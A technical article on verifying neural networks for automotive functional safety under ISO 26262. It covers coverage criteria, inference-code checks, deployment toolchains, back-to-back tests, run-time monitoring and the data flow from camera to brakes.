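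Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained eight models on tests with different levels of coverage and measured their accuracy on adversarial examples. Higher coverage didn't consistently lead to a better model. Retraining on coverage-guided tests protected a model against the method that had produced them, but not against attacks that use the network's gradients to find the small input changes that increase the error most. Retraining on examples from gradient-based attacks protected a model against those attacks, but not against the coverage-guided method.

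Yan and colleagues suggest this is because activating a neuron may not exercise a new piece of functionality the way running a new statement in a program usually does. A network's behaviour may instead depend on the whole set of values in a layer. In the small network, h2 is active for both (0.25, 1) and (0.5, 1.5), but only one of these inputs reveals the wrong factor.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the early successes of coverage-guided testing came from the search for adversarial examples, not from high coverage.

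*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a similar result for driving. It tested the perception module of Apollo, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic scenes. Its fuzzing tool changed the scenes step by step to raise neuron coverage, in 300 rounds each for the camera, the lidar and both together. Maximising neuron coverage didn't increase the number of undetected obstacles. It mostly produced scenes with obstacles on the left side of the car.

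Neural Coverage (NLC), a criterion proposed in 2023, measures how widely neurons' values vary and how they vary together, instead of counting neurons above a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so coverage falls although the test set has grown. NLC's developers had tried to prevent this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

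Their criticism of how researchers evaluate coverage also limits what the negative findings show, because Harel-Canada et al. and Yan et al. relied on adversarial examples too, and these are only one kind of fault. Developers also make mistakes in the model code or choose poor training settings, and there is still no comprehensive benchmark of such real faults. Neuron coverage might do better on them, but a team relying on it would have to show this for its own network.

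Even a better criterion would miss gaps in the training data if it measured only the network's own neurons. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set may reach high neuron coverage simply because it has the same biases as the training set. If the training images contained no pedestrians with umbrellas, the network may have no neurons that respond to them, and full coverage wouldn't reveal the omission.

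The criteria are also still difficult to use. According to *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026), existing implementations need different preparation, depend on outdated software or aren't public. The paper describes a tool that brings the main criteria together. Besides neuron coverage, the tool includes criteria based on input features and on decision boundaries. It also includes mutation scores, which count how many deliberately faulty versions of a network the tests can distinguish from the original.

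Neuron coverage can be useful for exploration, such as finding nodes that no test activates, but it isn't an adequate replacement for structural coverage in a safety case. The team should measure structural coverage on the inference code, where it keeps its usual meaning, and use tests against requirements as evidence for the network's behaviour.

### Whether interpretability can supply the missing specifications

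Interpretability researchers try to explain what the inner parts of a network do. If they could reliably determine what intermediate values mean, a team might be able to check whether data flow is correct in the second sense.

Schwalbe and Schels, working at the automotive supplier Continental, developed this idea in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (2020). They look for human concepts in the combined outputs of a layer instead of in single neurons. They train a small detector to predict from these outputs where a concept appears in the image. If the detector succeeds, engineers can treat its result as an additional output of the network and check rules about it, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian". They could also split the network at such layers into smaller parts with understandable interfaces.

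The researchers tested the detector on a network that sorted traffic signs into 15 classes with 98.2% accuracy. They used it to locate the digits on speed limit signs and scored the overlap between the predicted and actual positions, with 1 as a perfect match. For the digit 3, the best average score was 0.473. Other ways of training the detector gave scores as low as 0.011 for the same digit in the same network. A low score can therefore result from a poor detector even when the network uses the digit. The experiment used small images of standardised signs, and the researchers left pedestrian detection for future work.

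Newer methods, such as sparse autoencoders, can find many more concepts by breaking a layer's outputs down into a large number of features, many of which people can name. But describing what a network does doesn't specify what it should do. If an analysis shows that a group of nodes responds to the digit 3, this describes the result of training, including any mistakes, just as the formula for h2 does.

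A concept can become part of a specification if the team chooses it before training. Schwalbe and Schels propose concept enforcement, in which engineers select concepts, write rules for them and retrain the network if it breaks the rules. For example, the team could require a sign-reading network to output the digits as well as the speed limit. The digits would then have a required meaning, and the team could test them against labelled images. The nodes that compute the digits would still have no specification. The team would also have to show that the speed limit depends on the digit output, because the network might report the correct digits but use other features of the image to choose the limit.

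## Checking the code that runs the network

A trained network is deployed in the vehicle as weights and the inference code that computes with them. The inference code is ordinary software with loops, arrays and function calls, so ISO 26262's requirements on source code apply to it in full. This code can be correct even if training produced a factor of 0.5 instead of 2 for h2. But if the code reads h2 before updating it, a reviewer or an analysis tool can find the mistake without knowing what the network has learned.

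### Applying the ten design principles

Most inference code is written in an imperative language, usually C or C++. Salay and Czarnecki's objection that the ten design principles assume such a language therefore holds for the weights but not for most of this code.

| | Principle | Meaning for the weights | In the inference code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | One entry and one exit point | None | No early return leaves a layer's results half written | Static analysis |
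| 1b | No dynamic objects | None | The program reserves all buffers before the first inference | Memory map, search for allocation calls (including in libraries) |
| 1c | Initialization | Every weight has its trained value before the first inference | Running totals and stored states start from a defined value | Checksum of the loaded weights, data-flow analysis |
| 1d | No multiple use of names | None | Each buffer has its own name, even if two share memory | Compiler warnings |
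| 1e | Few global variables | None | Weights are read-only, and each shared buffer has a stated reason | List of global variables and the functions that write them |
| 1f | Restricted use of pointers | None | Each pointer stays inside one buffer of known size | Bounds analysis or proof |
| 1g | No implicit type conversions | Each weight has the right number format and scale factor | The code makes every change of format explicit | Compiler warnings, comparison with the model file |
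| 1h | No hidden flow | Each weight reaches the right operation | Values pass between operations only along the graph's arrows | Comparison of reads and writes with the graph |
| 1i | No unconditional jumps | None | Only loops, branches and calls | Static analysis |
| 1j | No recursions | None | A loop runs the time steps of a recurrent network | Call graph |

Fixed memory allocation (1b) also makes the code easier to analyse. In *Formal Safety Verification of ONNX Operators*, Sá, Liquito and Caixeiro used Frama-C, a tool that proves properties of C programs, and it timed out on code that allocated memory dynamically.

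According to later slides on this student project from HASLab, a Portuguese research laboratory, the tool proved all 325 required statements about a network's C code. It showed that none of the 27 intermediate buffers overlap, which is useful evidence for principle 1f. However, this proof only suits a program that gives every result its own memory. The three-slot memory plan for the small network would fail this check, although the plan is correct when the operations run in their intended order. A team that reuses memory has to prove instead that no operation overwrites a value that another still needs.

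Initialization faults can be hard to notice because the first inference is often correct. Suppose the code for y adds each product to a running total but never resets the total to zero. For the input (0.5, 0.5), the code first gives the correct result, −0.5. If the next input is (0.5, 0), the code adds the correct result, 0.5, to the old total, −0.5, and gets 0, so the alert doesn't sound. A test that restarts the program for every image would miss this fault.

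Type conversions need special attention in integer networks. Suppose the small network stores intermediate values with a scale of 0.01 and the weights of y with a scale of 0.02. For the input (1, 0.5), each hidden value is 50, and the weights 1, 2 and −1 are 50, 100 and −50. The products are 2,500, 5,000 and −2,500, which add up to 5,000. Multiplying by both scales gives 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 1, the correct output. If the code stores each product in an 8-bit variable, most processors keep only the last eight bits, so the products become −60, −120 and 60, which add up to −120. The output is then −120 × 0.01 × 0.02 = −0.024, and there is no alert.

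A published example shows how easily data can take the wrong path (1h). *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) concerns a tool that generates C code for neural networks in aircraft. It includes sample code for a network with two branches that runs on two processor cores. The second core should compute the lower branch. It copies the incoming data into the lower branch's array but applies the convolution to the upper branch's array, which it has never filled. It then sends back the lower branch's array.

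This is probably a copying mistake in the paper, since the text describes the schedule correctly. But a compiler might accept such code without a warning, because both arrays exist and have the right type. Comparing the reads and writes with the graph would reveal the mistake.

### From the trained model to the vehicle

A network usually passes through four steps on its way to the vehicle, and each can introduce faults.

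| Step | What the tools do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Write the graph and weights to a file, such as an ONNX file | Settings change meaning, or behaviour meant only for training remains |
| Optimisation | Merge, remove or quantize operations | An arrow disappears, or the network computes a different function |
| Compilation | Turn the graph into code for the processor | The memory plan is wrong, or the processor doesn't support a number format |
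| Execution | Load the weights and run the code | The program reads an old buffer, finishes late or uses damaged weights |

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) examines these steps for aviation. The report comes from a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Daedalean, a flight software company. It warns that operations with the same name in two tools may handle edge cases differently or have different default settings.

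Some operations also behave differently during training. Dropout, for example, switches off randomly chosen nodes so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. If the exported network still applies dropout, it could switch off h2 for the input (1, 0.5). The output would then be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 instead of 1, and the alert would not sound.

A team can catch some export faults by checking the file. According to ONNX, loading a model does not automatically run the ONNX checker, so the team has to run it separately. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) describes XCHECK, a tool that extracts rules from ONNX's documentation. For the absolute-value operation, the rules specify one input, one output and a list of permitted number formats. Checking a model against rules like these can reveal a number format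 that an operation doesn't allow, but not a wrong value in a permitted format.

The risk in optimisation depends on what the tool changes. Replacing 20 × 3 × 2 with 120 can't change the result, and Cima and colleagues expect that proofs for such changes to the graph might be easy. Quantisation and pruning (removing weights or nodes that contribute little) produce a different function. They cite an image network whose error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60% after pruning, but these figures don't show which images only the pruned network got wrong.

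Compilers also determine details that the model file doesn't specify. According to Valot and colleagues, a processor may keep an intermediate result at higher precision in a register but round it when the compiled code moves it to memory. They compiled their C code without optimisation, which makes the machine code easier to compare with the source but usually slower.

### Comparing the schedule with the graph

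If the schedule is fixed, a team can check the execution order before the program runs. The team lists the operations in the order of the generated code, with the buffers that each one reads and writes. For every read, the most recent write to that buffer must come from the operation shown as the source in the graph. This rule covers both conditions of the adapted order requirement.

In the three-slot example, h1 reads x1 from slot A. If h2 runs first, the last write to slot A comes from h2 instead of the input, so the check reports a fault. A tool can apply the same rule to a network with thousands of operations. The tool should use the exported graph, and the team has to account for every operation that the optimiser merged or removed.

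The check is easier when the generated code follows the structure of the network. ACETONE (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) was designed to generate C code that engineers can trace back to the network and whose worst-case execution time they can calculate. The tool sorts the layers into a legal order and generates code for them one after another, with a fixed buffer for each output.

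When the code runs on several cores, an operation's position in a list no longer guarantees its order. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues therefore give each core its own fixed list and add operations that send and receive data. A shared flag indicates to the receiving core when new data are ready and to the sending core when it may overwrite them. The scheme adds up to 2m(m − 1) variables for m cores, or 24 for four. A reviewer has to check these flags as well as the lists.

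For a network based on GoogLeNet, an image network with parallel branches, four cores reduced the calculated worst-case time by only 8%, from 29.0 to 26.8 billion processor cycles. Two large convolutions before the branches took up most of the time. In the part with parallel branches, the calculated time fell by 46%, and the time measured on a different processor fell by 31%. If a network has few parallel branches, one core and a single list may be better, because the small gain in speed from more cores may not justify the additional review.

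The number format can affect worst-case execution time more than the core count does. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) calculated worst-case times for one network on a 50 MHz processor designed for predictable timing. The times were about 0.75 seconds with 16-bit fixed-point numbers and 30.4 seconds with floating-point numbers.

Commercial generators now cover many more types of networks. In March 2026, emmtrix's *New Release* (2026) announced support for every operation in version 25 of ONNX's operator set, although not yet for all number formats. This addresses a problem for Valot and colleagues, who always had to adapt the exported model before their generators accepted it. The team still needs the checks, however, because support for an operation isn't evidence that the generated code is correct.

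Large neural networks that process camera images are harder to review. Cima and colleagues estimate that an object detector processing six 12-megapixel images per second could need about 10 trillion operations per second. They considered the processors with certification evidence too slow for such networks. GPUs are fast enough, but their drivers and the translation into machine instructions are often proprietary, so a team can't review every step. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues recommend ordinary processors only for small and medium-sized networks.

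The EU-funded SAFEXPLAIN project works on this problem for cars, trains and spacecraft. According to CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, by March 2024 its partners had analysed NVIDIA's Orin platform, chosen suitable settings and moved their case studies to it. They had also developed middleware, a software layer between the applications and the platform, to control how applications run, but had only laid the groundwork for guarantees on execution time.

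### Confidence in the tools

Reviewing every tool in the chain isn't practical. Cima and colleagues counted more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files in TensorFlow in April 2021. Under ISO 26262, a team instead assesses how it uses each tool. Following Part 8, the team first determines whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected. If so, the team assesses how likely it is to prevent or detect the malfunction. The results determine the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification (separate evidence that it is suitable). Clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in the frameworks and tools used to develop AI models.

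An exporter could write a wrong setting to the model file. If thorough tests of the deployed network would almost certainly reveal this error, the team can argue for level 1. The argument is weaker for the program that compares the outputs, because a fault there could hide faults in all the other tools. If the training framework produces bad weights, the outputs of the trained and deployed networks will still match, so only tests of the network's behaviour can reveal the problem.

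Aviation uses a similar principle. Cima and colleagues explain that DO-178C requires tool qualification if a tool replaces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. For model conversion, they suggest converting the model back and comparing the result with the original. This check takes little effort, but it can miss a mistake that both conversions make, such as using the same wrong default setting.

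A precise standard for the model file would also help. In 2023, Gauffriau and colleagues reported that a working group had started on a version of ONNX for aviation. The current effort, SONNX (Safe ONNX), is intended for safety-critical systems in general. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and the French research organisations ONERA and CEA among SONNX's members. It also announces two papers for 2026. The first specifies each operation mathematically and proves that a detailed implementation matches the specification. The second does the same for whole graphs. Its specification allows different execution orders, but the researchers prove that the implementation always gives the same result.

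*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code published with the first paper, generates C code from the proven implementations. Its only example of a complete network is a logistic regression, which is simpler than the small network with its hidden layer. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn also described the working group's results as initial. Teams can't yet rely on the profile for a full camera network, but the verified operations could already serve as a reference to help find out which version is wrong when the trained and deployed versions disagree.

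### Back-to-back tests

ISO 26262 lists a "back-to-back comparison test between model and code, if applicable" among its methods for testing units. Salay and Czarnecki judged this test not applicable to machine learning but gave no reason. In ordinary development, the model is a design, such as an executable block diagram, and the test checks whether the code behaves as designed. A neural network has no such design, because the trained network is itself the implementation.

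A team can still compare the network in the training framework with the version in the vehicle. Salay and Czarnecki's assessment supports this, because they considered another requirement, on differences between the test and target environments, even more important for machine learning than for ordinary software. The comparison shows whether deployment has preserved the trained function, but not whether that function is correct.

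Cima and colleagues distinguish three levels of agreement: equal outputs for every input, outputs within a stated limit for every input, and outputs that are equal or close only on average. Rounding often makes the first level unrealistic. The third is too weak on its own for most safety functions, because the outputs can differ greatly for a single pedestrian even when the average difference is small.

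Valot and colleagues show how to derive a limit for the second level from the network's requirements. Their network for estimating a helicopter's weight had a mean absolute error of 0.053, and the designers allowed 0.07, which left a margin of 0.017. If no output of the deployed network differs from the trained network's by more than 0.017, the mean absolute error on the same data can't exceed 0.07. The researchers calculated a limit for each of eight metrics and used the smallest, which was 0.008 for R², a measure of how much of the variation in the true values the network explains.

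The calculation for R² uses the average signed error of −0.017, in which positive and negative errors cancel out. This is sufficient if the deployment differences are unrelated to the network's own errors, but it is not a worst-case bound. If every difference makes an existing error larger, the calculation has to use the mean absolute error of 0.053, and the limit falls to about 0.003.

| Version of the network | Largest difference from the trained network | Limit 0.008 | Limit 0.003 |
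|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, generated C code on the embedded processor | 0.0000007 | pass | pass |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | pass | pass |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | pass | pass |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | pass | borderline |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | fail | fail |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | fail | fail |

Only the version in the first row ran on the embedded processor, while the others ran on a server. It also shows why one limit isn't enough. A coding fault that changes an output by 0.001 would pass even the stricter limit, although the difference is more than a thousand times the largest one measured for that version. A team should therefore set a second, tighter limit and investigate any difference above it. The procedure could be:

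1. For each requirement on the output, measure the trained network on labelled data and calculate the margin.
2. Convert each margin into a largest permitted output difference. The smallest of these is the acceptance limit.
3. Estimate the difference that correct code produces, for example by running the trained network with two number formats or libraries. Set the investigation limit slightly above this value. If it is higher than the acceptance limit, choose a more precise format or train a network with a larger margin.
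4. Choose test inputs that include the ends of the permitted range and cases close to a decision threshold. For a network that keeps a state, use whole sequences.
5. Give both versions exactly the same numbers, and run the deployed version on the vehicle's hardware. Compare the outputs before the decision threshold, and count changed decisions separately.
6. Insert known faults into a copy of the deployed version, such as an old h2 or a wrong scale factor, and confirm that the test detects them.
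7. Repeat the test after any change to the weights, tools, libraries or hardware.

The conversion in step 2 depends on what the network outputs. For object detection, Valot and colleagues move the corners of each predicted box by the proposed limit, in the direction that most reduces its overlap with the true box. They recalculate the detection score for several limits and choose the largest limit whose score still meets the requirement.

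Only the first two steps need labelled data. After that, the team can compare the two versions on any recorded driving data, which makes large tests much cheaper. But no finite test covers every input. Valot and colleagues used 4,288 samples for the helicopter network. Even if all of them had been independent and within the limit, up to about 0.07% of inputs could still have exceeded it, at 95% confidence. Successive measurements from one flight are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

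### Monitoring the sequence while driving

All these checks happen before the car is on the road. Hardware can still fail later, and another program can delay the network or overwrite its memory. A run-time monitor can check whether the operations finish in the planned order.

For the small network, the program could set one bit as each hidden node finishes: 001 for h1, 010 for h2 and 100 for h3. The monitor checks that the bits are 111 before the program computes y. If the program has skipped h2, the bits are 101, and the monitor can switch the function to a safe state. The program has to clear the bits before each inference, because bits left from the previous inference would hide a skipped node. If the nodes share memory, the monitor also has to check the additional order that the memory plan requires, such as h1 before h2.

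Control-flow checking applies the same idea in more detail. It divides the program into blocks without internal branches and gives each block a signature, a number that identifies it. As the program runs, additional instructions check whether a move from one block to another was permitted.

This method can miss most faults. Cosimi, Sini and colleagues (2023), in *Novel Control Flow Checking Implementations for Automotive Software*, tested it on an emulated microcontroller with an ASIL D function. They injected 1,000 faults, each by changing a random bit in the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. The method detected 230 of them. Of the 1,000 faults, 36 led to a wrong result, and the method missed 25 of those. The researchers add that it generally can't detect faults that only slow the program down. They propose a separate hardware monitor with a timer, but don't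 report a detection rate for it.

Inference code often uses the same multiplication routine for every layer, so the program can run that routine's blocks in the correct order while working on the wrong layer. Checking only the blocks would miss this error, so a monitor should also check completed operations. It should also use a timer to detect late results.

The monitor doesn't check the weights, but a checksum can detect that the factor for h2 has changed from 2 to 0.5 in memory. If training produced the 0.5, however, the checksum matches, every operation completes in the planned order, and the alert can still fail to sound.

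## Execution order and data flow between the network and other units

A network with good weights and correct inference code can still miss a pedestrian if another unit passes it the wrong numbers. The units around the network are ordinary software, so both properties apply to them in full. Property (c) includes the values that enter and leave the network.

According to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, a safety analysis of the software architecture covers interfaces and externally visible failures, not the inner processing of a unit. Engineers can therefore treat the network as a single unit and analyse its connections as they would those of a programmed unit.

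### From the camera image to the brakes

Suppose an emergency braking system takes a camera image every 50 ms and brakes if a pedestrian is too close.

| Step | Required order | Data passed on | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Fill the buffer before another unit reads it | Image and time of capture | The lower half of the buffer still contains the previous image |
| Pre-processing | Decode, resize, convert to floating point, normalise | 640 × 640 pixels with three colour values each | Red and blue change places, or the values have the wrong scale |
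| Network | Reset the state if necessary, then run once per image | Boxes around pedestrians, with scores | State from an earlier run remains |
| Post-processing | Wait for all outputs of the same run, then convert coordinates | Distances in metres | The boxes are in the wrong coordinate system |
| Braking decision | Wait for the new distances | Brake command | The decision uses distances from a stale image |

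AUTOSAR (2023), a partnership that standardises vehicle software, says the memory faults in ISO 26262 include inconsistent data caused by an update during reading. For example, pre-processing might read a buffer that the camera has only half filled. With two buffers, the camera can fill one while pre-processing reads the other, and the program swaps them only when both have finished.

Pre-processing can also fail because correct functions run in the wrong order. *MLModelScope* (2020), which describes a platform for evaluating models, found that the order of type conversion and normalisation matters. For example, normalisation might turn a pixel value p between 0 and 255 into p/127.5 − 1, so that 200 becomes 0.57. If the program normalises in whole numbers and converts to floating point afterwards, 200 and nearly every other value become 0. This violates property (a), as does the late comparison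 in the distance check.

Post-processing can convert the network's output coordinates incorrectly. Suppose the camera image has 1,920 × 1,200 pixels. Pre-processing shrinks it to 640 × 400 and adds 120 empty rows above and below to make it square. If the network finds a pedestrian's feet in row 340, they are in row (340 − 120) × 3 = 660 of the camera image. For a camera 1.2 m above a flat road, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and the horizon in row 600, the distance is 2,000 × 1.2 / (660 − 600) = 40 m. If post-processing doesn't subtract the empty rows, it gets row 1,020 and a distance of 5.7 m, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

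Smaller coordinate errors are harder to notice. An offset of half a row in the network's image is 1.5 rows in the camera image, which changes the 40 m to 39 m. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) reports that a half-pixel offset in stored detections and a difference in batch size reduced the share of detections matching a repeat run to 97.4%, below the required 99%. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) attributes a loss of 3.24 points in detection score to a similar mismatch, probably in how two implementations placed their sampling points.

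The design needs a rule for when to clear stored state. For example, the recurrent network that averages each new distance with its previous estimate might still hold 80 m from a car that has turned off the road when a new car appears at 20 m. The next two estimates are 50 m and 35 m, so an alert set at 40 m comes one reading late. If the state had been reset to 40 m, the first estimate would have been 30 m and the alert would have come on the first reading.

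Clearing state too early also causes trouble. In a driving system that *ADPerf* (2025) tested, dropped images led the tracking module to treat an obstacle as gone. When the obstacle reappeared, the system had no history for it and predicted its path poorly. The car then replanned so often that it froze. Settings are also state. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, a setting left over from earlier speed measurements in the same process changed the precision of matrix multiplication in the test runs.

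### Why networks hide wrong inputs

Suppose pre-processing swaps the two inputs of the small network, so that (1, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 1):

| | Correct input (1, 0.5) | Swapped input (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) | 0.5 | 0 |
| h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| h3 = ReLU(x2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| y = h1 + 2·h2 − h3 | 1 | 0 |
| Alert (y > 0) | yes | no |

The swapped input has the same shape, type and range as the correct one, and 0 is an ordinary output. The network can't raise an error, because weighted sums and ReLU work for any numbers. Programmed code can also hide a wrong input, but a programmer can write a check based on what each value means, which isn't possible for hidden nodes because they have no specified meaning.

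Faults can be even harder to notice in large networks because these networks tolerate some variation in their inputs. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes values from −1 to 1 but receives values from 0 to 1. The image looks washed out, and the network still recognises many objects, but with much lower accuracy. A developer who tries a few images may conclude that everything works.

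### How much accuracy mismatches cost

Qiu and colleagues introduced one pre-processing fault at a time into apps on Android phones and measured the results on public image collections. They scored object detection with mean average precision (mAP), which ranges from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

| Fault | Accuracy lost in image classification | mAP lost in object detection |
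|---|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1 to 3 points | 0.1 points |
| Swapped colour channels | 7 to 19 points | Up to 4 points |
| Wrong scale | Up to 20 points | Up to 4 points |
| Image rotated by 90 degrees | 21 to 39 points | Not stated |

The smaller losses in detection are more serious than they look because detectors usually start from a lower score. The five detectors in *SysNoise* (2023) scored only 30 to 37 mAP before any mismatch. The study trained more than 20 models with one set of tools and then changed single steps, such as image decoding, resizing or rounding. A mismatch in whether to add 1 when calculating box edges lowered detection scores by 2.2 to 3.4 mAP. All the mismatches together, including some inside the network, lowered scores by up to 10.67 mAP in detection and 9.97 points in classification.

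How images are resized can matter more than the network's number format. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) measured a loss of 1.07 points from resizing and cropping images differently, about nine times the loss from converting the network to 8-bit integers. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) compared two ways of resizing the same ultrasound images. The average error was 49.45 mm when the images were squeezed to fit the network's input format and 16.59 mm when they kept their proportions.

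The camera is part of the input path. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Cidon and colleagues in which 14 to 17% of images received different labels across mobile devices, partly because of image compression and processing in the device. A supplier's change to the camera software can therefore invalidate earlier tests of the network.

Training can reduce this sensitivity. In *SysNoise*, a network trained with one resizing method scored between 72.1% and 76.6%, depending on the method used in testing. After training with randomly mixed methods, it scored between 75.8% and 76.4%. Mixed training makes small differences less harmful, but developers still need to find swapped channels or a wrong scale.

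### What a stale image costs

At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m in 100 ms. An old image can do much more damage than this distance suggests if the network combines it with current data from another sensor. Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, tested this at the robotaxi company Zoox with a network that combines camera, lidar and radar data. The table gives the share of actual pedestrians and cars that the network found:

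| Camera input | Training | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised image | Synchronised data only | 37.6% | 74.5% |
| Image 100 ms too old | Synchronised data only | 5.7% | 45.6% |
| No camera data | Synchronised data only | 37.5% | 69.6% |
| Image 100 ms too old | Some stale data added | 34.4% | 73.7% |

The network trained only on synchronised data performed far better with no image than with an old one. It received the time differences between the sensors as an input, but it hadn't learned from examples how to handle larger ones. The researchers suggest training the network suitably, using stale data up to a limit such as 150 ms, and dropping older data. They report results only for a delay of 100 ms, so a team would have to test its own limit.

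The network's computing time also makes its output out of date. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) compared detections with where objects were when the output was due, rather than when the camera took the image. This lowered the detection score from 38.0 to 6.2. Object tracking, motion prediction and better scheduling raised it to 17.8.

In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) delayed the commands of a simulated self-driving car. Collision rates were 0 to 25% with delays of up to 100 ms and 83 to 100% with a delay of 200 ms. Each configuration had only six runs per town, and Weng and Yun also lengthened the interval between commands for delays of 100 ms or more, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delay. It does show that performance can drop suddenly instead of declining steadily.

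A chain of steps can be slow even when every step meets its deadline. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024) describes a common upper limit for the time from an event to the end of the chain, which is the sum of all the steps' periods and worst-case response times. Suppose pre-processing, the network and post-processing each start every 50 ms and need at most 10, 30 and 5 ms, while the braking decision starts every 10 ms and needs at most 2 ms. The limit is then 160 + 47 = 207 ms, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 2.9 m. If the network and post-processing instead start as soon as their inputs are ready, they no longer wait up to 50 ms each, and the limit falls to 107 ms, or 1.5 m of travel.

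### An interface specification and its tests

The architect should write down what crosses the network's boundary in enough detail for someone to test it. For the braking example, the specification could look like this:

| Item | Input | Output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 640 × 640 × 3 | Up to 100 boxes, each with four edges and a score | Send another shape and expect a rejection |
| Layout | Row, column, then red, green, blue | Left, top, right, bottom, score | Use an image with a red square in one corner |
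| Units | p/127.5 − 1 for pixel value p | Pixels of the 640 × 640 image | Place a dummy at a known distance |
| Range | −1 to 1 | 0 to 640 for edges, 0 to 1 for scores | Check that black gives −1 and white gives 1 |
| Timestamp | Time of capture | The same time, unchanged | Delay an image and check its reported age |
| Validity flag | Image complete and recent | Input valid and run complete | Disconnect the camera |
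| State reset | At start and after a gap of more than 200 ms | Mark on the first result after a reset | Run one sequence after two different histories and compare |

Errors in some of these items are easy to miss. A range check won't catch an input scaled from 0 to 1 when black should be −1, so the test also needs a black image. If post-processing gives its output a new timestamp, an old image looks recent. An empty list of pedestrians must differ from a missing result, or a disconnected camera will look like an empty road. The team should check the layout again after each model conversion, since *AIPC* (2026) warns that conversion tools may change it automatically.

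Tests with reference inputs should start from raw camera images, because the back-to-back test of the inference code gives both versions the same numbers and can't find a fault in the step that produces them. The reference images also have to be asymmetric. A grey image looks the same with red and blue swapped, so it can't reveal that fault, just as the input (0.5, 0.5) can't reveal swapped inputs in the small network.

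Qiu and colleagues' tool records the data at each step on the device, runs the same images through a reference version and compares the two sets of data. On the phones they tested, recording added at most 3 ms per image. The reference version is the weak point because developers often have to write it themselves and may repeat their mistakes in it. The team that trained the network should therefore supply the reference images and expected values.

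The comparison needs a tolerance for the network's output. Shin ran the same integer network on several processors, and any two that used different integer routines gave different labels to 35 to 42 of 1,000 images. One of these pairs was two ARM processors, so not every ARM system will produce the identical integer outputs that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found on their ARM boards. The tolerance for pre-processing can usually be much tighter than the tolerance for labels.

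The team can insert faults to check whether the tests work. ZVEI reproduces guide words from ISO 26262 that help in choosing these faults, including "too late", "out of sequence" and "stuck-at". For the camera, these become a delayed image, two images in the wrong order and a repeated image. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) used repeated frames and found that performance fell in proportion to the share of repeated frames. The team should also insert faults specific to networks, such as swapped channels, a wrong scale and a skipped reset.

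Timing tests should cover the whole path from the camera sensor onwards. In *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026), the software needed 30.1 ms per image, but a typical USB camera added 50 to 100 ms. The test increased the camera delay from 0 to 500 ms in steps of 33 ms across 24 scenarios, which shows the delay at which warnings start to come too late. In the car, the braking unit should compare the time of capture with the current time before every decision and treat data that is too old as invalid.

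### Preventing interference from other software

A car's computer may run the braking system next to less critical programs. ISO 26262 requires freedom from interference, which means that a fault in software with a lower ASIL can't make software with a higher ASIL fail. AUTOSAR describes protection against four groups of faults:

| Group | Example | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A music app overwrites the list of pedestrians | Separate memory areas, enforced by hardware |
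| Timing | Map software occupies the processor and the network finishes late | Time limits in the operating system and a watchdog timer |
| Execution | The program skips post-processing | Supervision of the order of checkpoints |
| Exchange of information | A speed message gets lost or arrives twice | Message counter and checksum |

The alternative is to develop all the software on the computer to the highest ASIL. ZVEI notes that this is difficult with third-party software whose development process is unknown, which is often the case for GPU drivers.

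These protections have gaps that matter for networks. Programs in the same memory area can still overwrite each other's data, so the architect has to decide which units share an area. A checksum detects data that changed in transit but not data that was already wrong when sent. For example, the checksum still matches if pre-processing swaps the colour channels before calculating it.

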